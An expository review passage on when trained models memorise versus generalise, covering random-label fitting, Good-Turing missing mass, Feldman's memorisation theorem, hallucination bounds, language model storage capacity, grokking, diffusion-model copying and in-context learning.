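A learner can also reach the optimum on its training sample by storing the answers. Ngo's objection to Hubinger's definition relied on this possibility. Such a learner's error on new inputs depends mainly on how often they repeat old ones, and we can calculate it for simple distributions. On some distributions, though, a learner that avoids memorising does worse on new inputs than one that memorises.

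### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to all the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that nothing in a picture helped to predict its label. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on this data without changing any settings.

| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
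|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (for images) | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Perceptron with three hidden layers | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Perceptron with three hidden layers | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. The two networks in each pair of rows have the same design, size, optimiser and training accuracy, yet only one learned anything about photographs. Zero training error alone is therefore not evidence of how well a network will do on unseen inputs.

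The networks in the table were trained without regularisation, which means techniques that discourage a model from fitting noise, such as penalising large parameters. Inception still fitted the random labels when such a penalty was added. A larger version of Inception reached 95.20% training accuracy on ImageNet with about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones.

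When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A single network can thus learn the pattern that remains and memorise the randomly labelled examples.

A network does not have to be very large to do this. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels on *n* different inputs of *d* numbers each. The network first combines the *d* numbers into one, so that the inputs lie at different points on a line. Each of *n* hidden units then switches on just before one of these points. Each unit affects the output at its own point and later ones but not earlier ones, so we can choose the units' weights one at a time, in order along the line, to make every output correct. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this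 takes 103,072 parameters, while the Inception network had about 1.6 million.

This is a difficulty for explanations based on uniform convergence, which requires training loss and population loss to be close for every function the learner might choose. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why. If training effectively chose from a small set of simple functions, the networks would have had high training error on random labels. They fit those labels, so a small set of simple functions cannot explain why the same networks do well on true labels.

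### The error of a lookup table

Suppose that every input has one correct label and that a lookup table stores the label of each input in its training sample. The table is right whenever a new input repeats an old one, so

$$\text{population error} = \text{missing mass} \times \text{error rate on unseen inputs}$$

The missing mass is the combined frequency of the inputs absent from the sample. Nobody can measure it directly without knowing the distribution, but Alan Turing found a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of singletons, which are inputs that occur exactly once. If a sample of 1,000 contains 120 singletons, the estimated missing mass is 12%.

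To see why this works, pick any one of the *n* draws. It is a singleton if none of the other *n* − 1 draws matches it, which is the same as being a new input for someone who has seen only those *n* − 1. Averaging over samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{singletons}}{n}\right] = \sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^{n-1} = \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass after } n-1 \text{ draws}]$$

One more draw hardly changes the missing mass of a large sample, so the estimate is nearly unbiased.

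A Zipf distribution is an example with many rare inputs. The *i*th most common input has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, a pattern that word frequencies in a language roughly follow. With 50,000 possible inputs, the most common one makes up 8.8% of draws and the rarest about one in 570,000. If there are ten equally likely labels, and one input's label gives no information about another's, a table that guesses on unseen inputs is wrong on 90% of them.

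| Sample size | Missing mass | Population error of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 17.0% | 15.3% |
| 500,000 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 5,000,000 | 0.00014% | 0.00013% |

The first tenfold increase in data cuts the error by a factor of about seven, and the second cuts it by a factor of about 17,000. After 500,000 draws, the rarest input has appeared 0.9 times on average, so many rare inputs are still missing from the sample. After five million draws, it has appeared nearly nine times on average, and hardly any input is missing.

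If the inputs vary continuously, as in von Luxburg and Schölkopf's example of a classifier that stores every label, the missing mass stays at 100% however large the sample. Unlike in the earlier case, even infinite data doesn't make the lookup table perfect, and it is still wrong 90% of the time.

A nearest-neighbour classifier also stores the whole sample, but it improves on continuous inputs when nearby inputs tend to have the same label. The lookup table doesn't improve on them because its stored answers never affect its answers to other inputs.

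### When a learner has to memorise

In the Zipf case, a learner that declined to store rare labels would do worse than the table. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out by how much. The starting point is a definition that separates memorising a label from merely getting it right. Let *A* be a learning algorithm, *S* the training sample, and *S*<sup>∖*i*</sup> the same sample without example *i*. Then

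$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here *h* is the trained model, and the probabilities are over any randomness in training. A typical photograph of a cat scores close to zero, because a model trained without it would still label it a cat. A mislabelled photograph scores close to one if the model reproduces the wrong label only because the photograph was in the sample.

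This score, averaged over examples and samples, equals the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new inputs, apart from a tiny correction for the missing example. Inception's test accuracies therefore imply an average score of about 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with true ones.

Feldman's theorem concerns a learner that does not know in advance how common each input is. For a noise-free task, its simplest form is

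$$\text{error}(A) \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} \;+\; \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

In the second formula, α is the frequency of an input picked at random from the list of possible inputs. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of an input that has appeared exactly once in *n* draws. A model that gets such an input wrong will, on average, make that mistake on a fraction τ₁ of later inputs. The full theorem adds similar terms for inputs that have appeared twice, three times and so on.

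In the Zipf case with 50,000 draws, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. Singletons make up 17% of the sample, so they account for 0.47 × 17%, or 8.0%, of future inputs. A learner that guesses their labels gets nine tenths of them wrong, which would raise its error from the table's 15.3% to about 22.5%.

Some singletons are not worth storing, but the learner cannot distinguish them from the rest. Suppose half of all draws come from 500 moderately rare inputs, each with frequency one in a thousand, and the other half come from 500,000 very rare inputs, each with frequency one in a million. A sample of 1,000 contains about 184 singletons of the first kind and 500 of the second. Storing the label of a moderately rare input gives the right answer for 0.1% of future inputs, while storing that of a very rare one helps with only 0.0001%. Since both kinds have appeared once, the learner must store all 684 to get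 the benefit of the 184. If there are two equally likely labels, storing all 684 lowers the error by about 9 percentage points.

The benefit of memorising singletons depends on some inputs having frequencies around 1/*n*. If every input were either so common that it appeared many times or so rare that it would almost never appear again, ignoring singletons would barely worsen predictions.

The "lowest achievable error" in the theorem is the best any learner could do with a sample of this size. The Bayes-optimal predictor has zero error on the task, but no learner can find it from 50,000 examples. Memorisation is a way to use limited data well. With unlimited data from these 50,000 inputs, every input would appear many times. Removing one example would then change no answer, so the perfect learner would have memorised nothing by Feldman's definition.

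Mislabelled examples complicate this only a little. Suppose that 30% of the training labels are replaced by labels chosen at random from the ten classes. A singleton's label is still correct 73% of the time, compared with 3% for each alternative, so the learner should memorise it. Not memorising singletons now lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points instead of 7. But if an input appears ten times and one label differs from the other nine, the learner should ignore that label. The best learner will then memorise many labels without interpolating the sample.

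### From rare inputs to rare kinds of input

Photographs almost never repeat, so a model can rarely reuse a memorised answer on an identical photograph. Feldman extends the theorem by grouping inputs into subpopulations, such as pictures of one bird species from one angle. If a model's answer to one picture tends to carry over to the rest of its group, memorising the only training example from a group improves accuracy on the whole group. Not fitting that example lowers accuracy by the same amount as before, multiplied by a number that measures how reliably the answer carries over.

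Some evidence for this comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model and so limits memorisation. Feldman cites a comparison in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. In other experiments, private models mostly failed on outliers and unusual examples, and lost more accuracy on poorly represented groups. Private training also adds noise, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of memorisation. In a more direct test, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorised examples from the training sets of image classifiers, and accuracy on new images fell significantly.

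A memorised fact can also help with inputs that belong to no group in the training sample. For example, a learner might predict the total on a shopping receipt. Bread and milk appear on hundreds of receipts, so it learns their prices. Saffron appears on one receipt and truffles on another, and the learner gets both prices by fitting those two totals exactly. It can then predict the total for a basket containing both saffron and truffles, even though it has never seen them together.

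Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, proved a result of this kind for linear models. If the training outputs contain noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on a combination of *t* features that each appeared once is at most about σ²*t*. In their experiments with neural networks, memorisation helped only when the network's design let it recombine what it had stored. They trained networks to add three handwritten digits, and inserted characters from other alphabets that appeared only once each. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results could handle new pairs of these characters, provided they had memorised the training data. Networks that processed all three images together did much worse, as did networks with regularisation strong enough to prevent memorisation.

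### When fitting the noise does harm

The usual advice in statistics is to avoid fitting noise. Cheng and Barber (*Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, 2026) derive conditions under which this advice is right and others under which it is wrong. They study linear regression with at least as many parameters as examples, where some choice of parameters always fits the training outputs exactly. The outputs contain random noise with variance σ², so training error is about σ² for a model that fits none of the noise and zero for one that fits all of it.

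In the simplest case, each example is a noisy measurement of a different parameter, and the parameters themselves follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. The best estimate of a parameter is its measurement multiplied by 1/(1 + σ²), which leaves a training error of

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{1+\sigma^2}$$

If σ² is 0.01, the best estimator's training error is 1% of the noise variance, so it fits nearly all of the noise, and an estimator that avoids fitting the noise predicts worse. If σ² is 100, the best estimator's training error is 99% of the noise variance, and an estimator that fits the data exactly predicts worse.

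For other distributions of the parameters, there are two thresholds. Heavy overfitting is harmful once σ² exceeds *V*, the variance of the noise-free outputs. Near-interpolation is necessary when σ² is well below 1/*J*, where *J* is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability density of those outputs changes from point to point. The two thresholds are equal for a normal distribution. If most parameters are close to zero, 1/*J* is much lower than *V*, so memorisation is necessary only when there is very little noise. Between the thresholds, the best amount of overfitting can rise and fall as the noise increases, and Cheng and Barber leave that region as an open problem.

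This fits well with Feldman's result, although the two use different definitions of memorisation. In the Zipf example, the labels are reliable and the rest of the sample gives no information about a singleton's label. As in the low-noise regression, memorising is worthwhile because the individual observation is the best information available.

The choice of inputs also matters. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a task in which most labels follow a rule and a fraction ε are random "facts". The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts, and they act as noise when the learner is fitting the rule, since half of them contradict it by chance. The learner is tested both on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the facts when they come up again. Someone learning English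 verbs similarly needs both the rule that gives "jumped" and the exception "went".

For kernel methods, which compare inputs using a fixed measure of similarity, Farné and colleagues found that the regularisation that works best on new inputs often makes the model forget some of the facts. Only certain kernels allow one model to do as well as possible on new inputs and also recall every fact. In experiments based on CIFAR-10, these two aims conflicted much less in deeper networks that learned their own representations. So a model can have the lowest population loss on new inputs and still do worse than another on inputs it has already seen, in which case it is perfect only by a standard that ignores recall.

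### Facts that appear once in a language model's training data

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects these errors to singletons, using questions whose answers follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. A language model can learn Einstein's birthday because it appears in many training documents. If someone's birthday appears in none, the model can do no better than spread its probability over 365 dates, and almost any date it gives will be wrong. The missing mass is the share of questions whose answers appear in no training document, and the singleton rate estimates it.

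In their model of the problem, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and the training text contains no errors. The text sometimes answers a question and sometimes says "I don't know". Let sr be the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by the number of training examples *N*. Let |*E*| be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Then with a probability of at least 99%, a trained model's rate of false answers satisfies

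$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their true total. Training on log loss tends to make δ small, because if δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of these answers up or down would reduce the loss.

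With a billion examples, 364 wrong dates per person and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point, so a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues give an efficient method that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20%, so the bound is nearly tight. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

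A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, and neither does one that only recites training documents, but both predict new text badly. A model that exactly matched the distribution of error-free text, and so had the lowest possible population loss, would not hallucinate either, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it would need a prohibitive amount of data. These hallucinations therefore result from limited data.

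Later training can encourage guessing for a different reason, which more data does not remove. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an unsure model gets its highest expected score by guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *t* is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of −1, so the model should say "I don't know" instead.

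In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. If the training data is all true, a model that hallucinates must be innovating. They prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates, with high probability, if true statements are rare among all possible statements and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. So giving up calibration helps a model avoid hallucinating only if it also stops producing new statements.

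An earlier lower bound on hallucination under these assumptions, proved by Kalai and Vempala, disappeared for very large training sets, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on training set size. More data can still help by making the model produce unseen statements less often, but it does not make the ones it still produces more reliable.

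The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true rules out generalisation. Under it, a correct sum that nobody has written down is no more plausible than an incorrect one. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, observe that it would also make scientific discovery practically impossible. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that are plausible given the data but not settled by it. If each frontier statement a model produces has a 10% chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for every nine hallucinations.

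To test this, they trained language models on data with different shares of facts that appeared only once. The models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences with a given effect. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In both tasks, models whose data contained more facts seen only once made more discoveries. The share of such facts therefore helps to predict how often a model produces new truths as well as new falsehoods, at least in fields where the data makes some unseen statements more plausible than others.

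### How much a language model can store

A language model that completes a sentence from its training data may have memorised the sentence, or it may simply be good at English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by counting bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the true distribution of text. The unintended memorisation of an example *x* is approximately

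$$\log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\; p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup> and the trained model gives it 2<sup>−40</sup>, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it. If both models can work out a sum in the text, the answer adds nothing to this total. What a model has learned about the process that generates the data counts as generalisation.

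To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, the usual design for language models, on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048, so each sequence contained 704 bits and there were no patterns to generalise from. As the data set grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits increased the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

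We can use this figure to check whether a large language model could be a lookup table for its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. This estimate extrapolates from models with at most 20 million parameters, but it would have to be too low by a factor of hundreds for the model to store all the text. The model could still memorise some passages, particularly ones that appear often.

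On real text, models memorised more as the data set grew, until its size reached their capacity. Beyond that point, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. Test loss got worse as the size of the data set approached capacity and improved rapidly once it exceeded capacity, a pattern known as double descent. With large data sets from which Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates, models completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen, and nearly all the successful completions were due to generalisation.

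Morris and colleagues suggest that this may be because a model with no room left for individual examples has to save space by storing what the examples have in common. That may be right for text, but on some tasks models can generalise without running out of room.

### A race between memorising and generalising

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of all possible division questions modulo a prime number *p*, where numbers wrap around after *p* − 1. On such tasks, networks sometimes reach perfect training accuracy long before they do well on new questions, a delay known as grokking.

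Grokking seems to depend on more than whether a model is large enough to store the training answers. For *p* = 113, there are 6,328 training questions, and storing arbitrary answers to them takes about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, counting only information about the labels, so a model with about 55,000 parameters should be able to store them. But somewhat larger models learned to divide without memorising first, and their accuracy on new questions rose together with their training accuracy.

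Song and Ye explain this by comparing two speeds. They measured how long each model took to learn division, and how long a model of the same size took to fit the same quantity of random labels. (For some diffusion models and in-context learning tasks, one can write down the memorising predictor exactly and compare a model with it.) Memorisation time depended mainly on *f*, the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels would fill:

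$$\text{epochs to memorise} \approx 12.1 \times e^{11.1 f}$$

Memorising the labels takes about 3,100 epochs (passes through the training data) when they fill half of a model's capacity, but only about 37 when they fill a tenth. As models get larger, the time to generalise falls less steeply than the time to memorise. Small models therefore learn the rule before they can memorise the answers, while larger ones memorise first and generalise later, which is called grokking.

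The model size at which the two times are equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, with a consistent gap between the two sizes. The fitted curves also implied that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. When Song and Ye tested 197 and 199, no model size showed a delay in all ten runs. The time to generalise may include some memorising, so the two measurements are not fully independent. Still, the models that generalised immediately could have stored a lookup table that fitted the training sample equally well, but training reached the rule first.

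## Two settings where both optimal predictors can be written down

In two settings, we can write down both the best predictor for the training sample and the best predictor for the distribution behind it, and then check which one a trained network resembles. The settings are image generation by diffusion models and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that any finite sample gives rise to such a pair of predictors, the first of which treats the sample as if it were the whole distribution.

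### Two optimal denoisers

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. During training, the program adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of a training image *y*, and the network has to recover *y* from the resulting noisy image *x*. The loss is the squared distance between the network's output and *y*. Training covers a range of noise levels, from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image.

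Under squared loss, the best guess is the average of all the images that *x* could have come from, weighted by how probable each one is. If only the training sample counts, the candidates are the training images *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The probability density of the noise that turns *y*ᵢ into *x* is proportional to exp(−‖*x* − *y*ᵢ‖²/2σ²). The optimum for the training sample, which Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) set out in *Beyond Sample Copying*, is therefore

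$$D_{\text{sample}}(x,\sigma) = \frac{\sum_i y_i \, e^{-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The population optimum is the same kind of average, taken over every image the distribution can produce.

For example, suppose an image is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the training sample contains only −1 and +1. The population optimum for a noisy value *x* is *x*/(1 + σ²), which is a little closer to the mean of zero than *x* is. If the noisy value is 0.5 and σ is 0.3, the training point +1 is 0.5 away and −1 is 1.5 away, so +1 is about 67,000 times as likely to be the source. The sample optimum therefore predicts 1.00, while the population optimum predicts 0.46 because a normal distribution produces many values near 0.5.

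| Noise level σ | Sample optimum at *x* = 0.5 | Population optimum at *x* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When the noise is high, both optimal predictors return roughly the average of the data. As the noise decreases, the sample optimum's output approaches the nearest training point, while the population optimum returns its input almost unchanged.

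This is why generating with the sample optimum produces copies. Each step moves *x* towards the current guess. In the last steps, when little noise remains, that guess is the nearest training point, so *x* ends up there. In a standard version that adds no further randomness, every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1. With the population optimum, the same procedure divides the starting value by √(1 + σ²). A starting value of 1.58 at a noise level of 3 ends at 0.5, which is not in the training sample.

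The two denoisers also have very different losses. At a noise level of 0.3, they are:

| Denoiser | Loss on noisy training points | Loss on noisy fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Sample optimum | 0.001 | 0.41 |
| Population optimum | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The image classifiers trained by Zhang and colleagues fitted every training label and still recognised most new photographs. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that a diffusion model cannot do both, because one that has fully memorised its training images generates copies of them. The difference comes from the noise used to train diffusion models. A classifier's training loss depends only on its outputs for the training images, so it can still produce sensible outputs for other images. But random noise can turn a training image into any other image, though usually with a tiny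 probability. The denoising loss therefore has exactly one best output for every possible input, and a model that produces all of them cannot generalise.

A larger sample brings the two optima together, but extremely slowly. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) considers *d*-dimensional data drawn from a mixture of normal distributions. With about *d*<sup>*d*</sup> examples, the sample is so close to the distribution that memorising and generalising are effectively the same. For 32 by 32 pixel grey images, that would take more than 10<sup>3,000</sup> images. If the number of examples grows only as a fixed power of *d*, the sample and the distribution stay a definite distance apart.

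### When diffusion models start to copy

In practice, diffusion models mostly generate new images, so their training must end before they reach the sample optimum. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long models train before they generate copies of their training images. They trained U-Nets, a common type of image network, on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

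Networks with 4 million parameters produced good images after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many photographs they were trained on. The first copies of training photographs appeared after about 300 steps per photograph, which is 300,000 steps for a thousand photographs and 3 million for ten thousand. Between these two points, the networks generated good images that were not copies. By these figures, the interval disappears with fewer than about 330 photographs.

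Training loss and test loss were nearly equal at first, but then training loss kept falling while test loss rose. They diverged after a number of steps that was also proportional to the sample size, though somewhat before the first copies appeared. With 32,768 photographs, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps.

The delay is proportional to the sample size even when each photograph has been used equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using every photograph at every step, so that at any given step, networks with small and large samples had been trained on each photograph the same number of times. When each step used at most 512 photographs, a sample ten times as large took ten times as many steps to use each photograph equally often, so repetition alone might have explained the delay.

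Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to neural networks' tendency to learn smooth functions first, since the sample optimum is far more jagged than the population optimum at low noise. In the example with two training points, the population optimum is a straight line, while the sample optimum at a noise level of 0.3 is close to a step from −1 to +1 at zero.

They worked out the timing exactly for a simplified network whose first layer is random and never changes. Training then splits into separate components, and the error in each shrinks as *e*<sup>−λτ</sup>, where τ is the training time and λ is the component's rate. A component with a rate of 1 is 95% learned at time 3, and one with a rate of 0.001 reaches that point at time 3,000. In a network with many more parameters than examples, the components that matter fall into two groups. The fast components have rates that do not depend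 on the sample size, and learning them brings the network near the population optimum. The slow components fit the individual examples, and the time they need grows in proportion to the number of examples.

*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) later found much the same relationship. Memorisation began after a time roughly proportional to the sample size raised to a power between 1.0 and 1.1, both for diffusion models and for GPT-style models that predict the next token. Larger networks start to memorise sooner. In Bonnaire and colleagues' face experiments, doubling the width of the network halved both the time it took to produce good images and the time it took to start producing copies, although they tested only networks of 1 to 16 million parameters. A network with too little capacity for its sample never produces copies, however long it trains.

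Buchanan and colleagues compare training losses to predict how large a network must be before it memorises. A small network can store only some of its training examples and would do badly on noisy versions of the rest, so it gets a lower training loss by generalising. Above a certain size, a network gets a lower loss by storing examples. In experiments with artificial data, trained networks switched from generalising to memorising very close to the predicted size.

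Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models do not copy because their training sets are so big that training ends long before copying would begin. What a model learns before that point is less clear. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the generated images improved, got worse and then improved again, according to two measures that compare them with real images as a group. Nobody has a confirmed explanation for this. Neither measure can detect memorisation, because a set of copied training images resembles the test images about as closely as a set of good new images does.

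Overfitting can begin without copying. Kaiser and Kollmann added the same amount of noise to training images and to unseen ones, then tested how well two families of high-quality image models, EDM and EDM2, removed it. The models removed the noise more accurately from the training images, and the gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller data sets. With enough training, the error on unseen images began to rise while the error on training images kept falling.

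The gap was widest at intermediate noise levels. To explain this, Kaiser and Kollmann imitate an imperfect model by blurring each training point slightly before they compute the optimum. With a blur of 0.3 in the two-point example, the prediction for an input of 0.5 at a noise level of 0.3 falls from 1.00 to 0.75, which is nearer the population optimum. Whether or not an image comes from the training set, such a model predicts the average at high noise and returns its input nearly unchanged at very low noise. The positions of the training points matter much only at noise levels in between.

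Diffusion models also differ from Feldman's ideal learner in what they memorise first. Feldman's learner gains most from storing examples it could not predict from the rest. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports experiments on artificial data built from a hierarchy of rules, some used more often than others. The models first learned the rules and generated valid new examples. When they later began to copy training examples, they tended to copy those built from common rules before unusual ones, even though each example appeared only once in the training set.

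A theory from August 2026 adds a stage between generalising and copying. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analyse kernel methods, which behave like very wide neural networks under certain conditions. They assume that the number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions. Training has three stages:

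1. The model learns a linear denoiser, which reflects how the features of the data vary together. It generalises.
2. The training loss falls almost to zero because the model adds a narrow bump around each training example. Away from the bumps, it forgets what it had learned and treats the data as pure noise.
3. The model approaches the sample optimum, which reproduces the training examples.

In the second stage, the model has overfitted its loss and stopped generalising, but it has not started copying its training examples. The theory is seriously limited as an account of real image models, because the models it describes can at best generate samples from a normal distribution with the right pattern of variation, and such samples don't look like a set of photographs.

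### Seen urns and new urns

Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. To study this, researchers draw a finite set of tasks from a wider distribution and train a model only on those tasks. Each training sequence is newly generated from one of the tasks, picked at random, so training can continue indefinitely without repeating a sequence or introducing another task.

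Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a version in which each task is an urn with fixed proportions of coloured balls. The model sees a series of balls drawn from one urn, each put back before the next draw, and predicts the next colour. They define two ideal Bayesian predictors with different priors. The memorising predictor assumes that the urn is one of those used in training, and the generalising predictor assumes that it comes from the wider distribution.

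With two colours, suppose that urns in the wider distribution are equally likely to have any proportion of red, and that training used *D* urns with red proportions *p*₁ to *p*<sub>*D*</sub>. After *r* red balls and *b* blue ones, the two predictors give these probabilities that the next ball is red:

$$\text{memorising: } \frac{\sum_j p_j \cdot p_j^{\,r}(1-p_j)^b}{\sum_j p_j^{\,r}(1-p_j)^b} \qquad\qquad \text{generalising: } \frac{r+1}{r+b+2}$$

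Suppose there were two training urns, one 20% red and the other 90% red, and the draws so far are three red balls and one blue. The 90% urn produces that sequence with probability 0.0729 and the 20% urn with probability 0.0064. The memorising predictor therefore assigns a probability of 0.92 to the urn being the 90% one, and 0.84 to the next ball being red. The generalising predictor assigns red a probability of 4/6, or 0.67.

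If both predictors are now tested on a new urn that is half red, neither training urn matches it, but the 20% urn fits the draws better. The probability of drawing a red ball and then a blue one is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the 20% urn and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the other. After ten red balls and ten blue ones, the memorising predictor therefore assigns odds of 315 to 1 to the 20% urn, and these odds tend to grow with more draws. Its predicted probability of red is about 0.2, while the generalising predictor's is 0.5. In the long run, the memorising predictor's loss on this urn is 0.92 nats per draw and the generalising predictor's is 0.69.

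On the training urns, the memorising predictor is only slightly better, by about 0.01 nats per draw. Over 128 draws, its total loss is at most 0.69 nats higher than that of a predictor that is told which urn it is, by the same argument that bounds the loss of Solomonoff induction. The generalising predictor's total loss is about 2.1 nats higher than that same baseline on average.

The memorising predictor keeps this advantage even with infinite data, if all the data comes from the same two urns. It is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution, so it has the lowest population loss as well as the lowest loss on a large enough training sample. The generalising predictor is Bayes-optimal for the distribution that includes new urns.

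Either training urn could produce a sequence that is half red, so such sequences are within the support of the training distribution. Perfect training therefore fixes the answer to them, and that answer is wrong for the new, half-red urn. But these sequences are rare in training. Exactly ten of 20 draws are red about 0.1% of the time with a training urn, compared with 18% with the half-red urn. As with other rare inputs, a network can answer these sequences quite differently from the memorising predictor and still be close to the lowest possible training loss.

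### How many tasks, and how varied

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compares transformers with the two optimal predictors on linear regression. Each task is a list *w* of eight coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. A prompt contains up to 16 inputs *x*, each with an output equal to *w* · *x* plus noise, and the model predicts each output from its input and the pairs before it.

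The memorising predictor has the same form as the sample-optimal denoiser. It uses a weighted average of the coefficient lists from training, and the weight of list *w*ᵢ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. A training task gets more weight the better it fits the pairs in the prompt. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which fits new coefficients to those pairs and shrinks them slightly towards zero.

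Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. Those trained on more tasks behaved more like ridge regression. Their training loss was above the minimum, but they did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor would have. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the ability to solve new tasks depends on not reaching the optimum for the training distribution.

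Training on more sequences per task moved the transformer towards the memorising predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold, and towards ridge regression when it was above. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, or about 2,900 for a smaller transformer. Penalising large parameters lowered the threshold. Adding layers or making them wider raised it, so larger networks memorise more readily here too.

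*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a simplified model whose training can be followed mathematically. The training loss fell throughout with both 10 and 100 tasks, but the test loss rose with 10 tasks and fell steadily with 100.

The variety of the tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) treated each regression task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When the limit was well below 120 degrees, the transformers did well on tasks within it and worse on tasks beyond it. When it was about 120 degrees or more, they did equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the fixed direction. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135 degrees.

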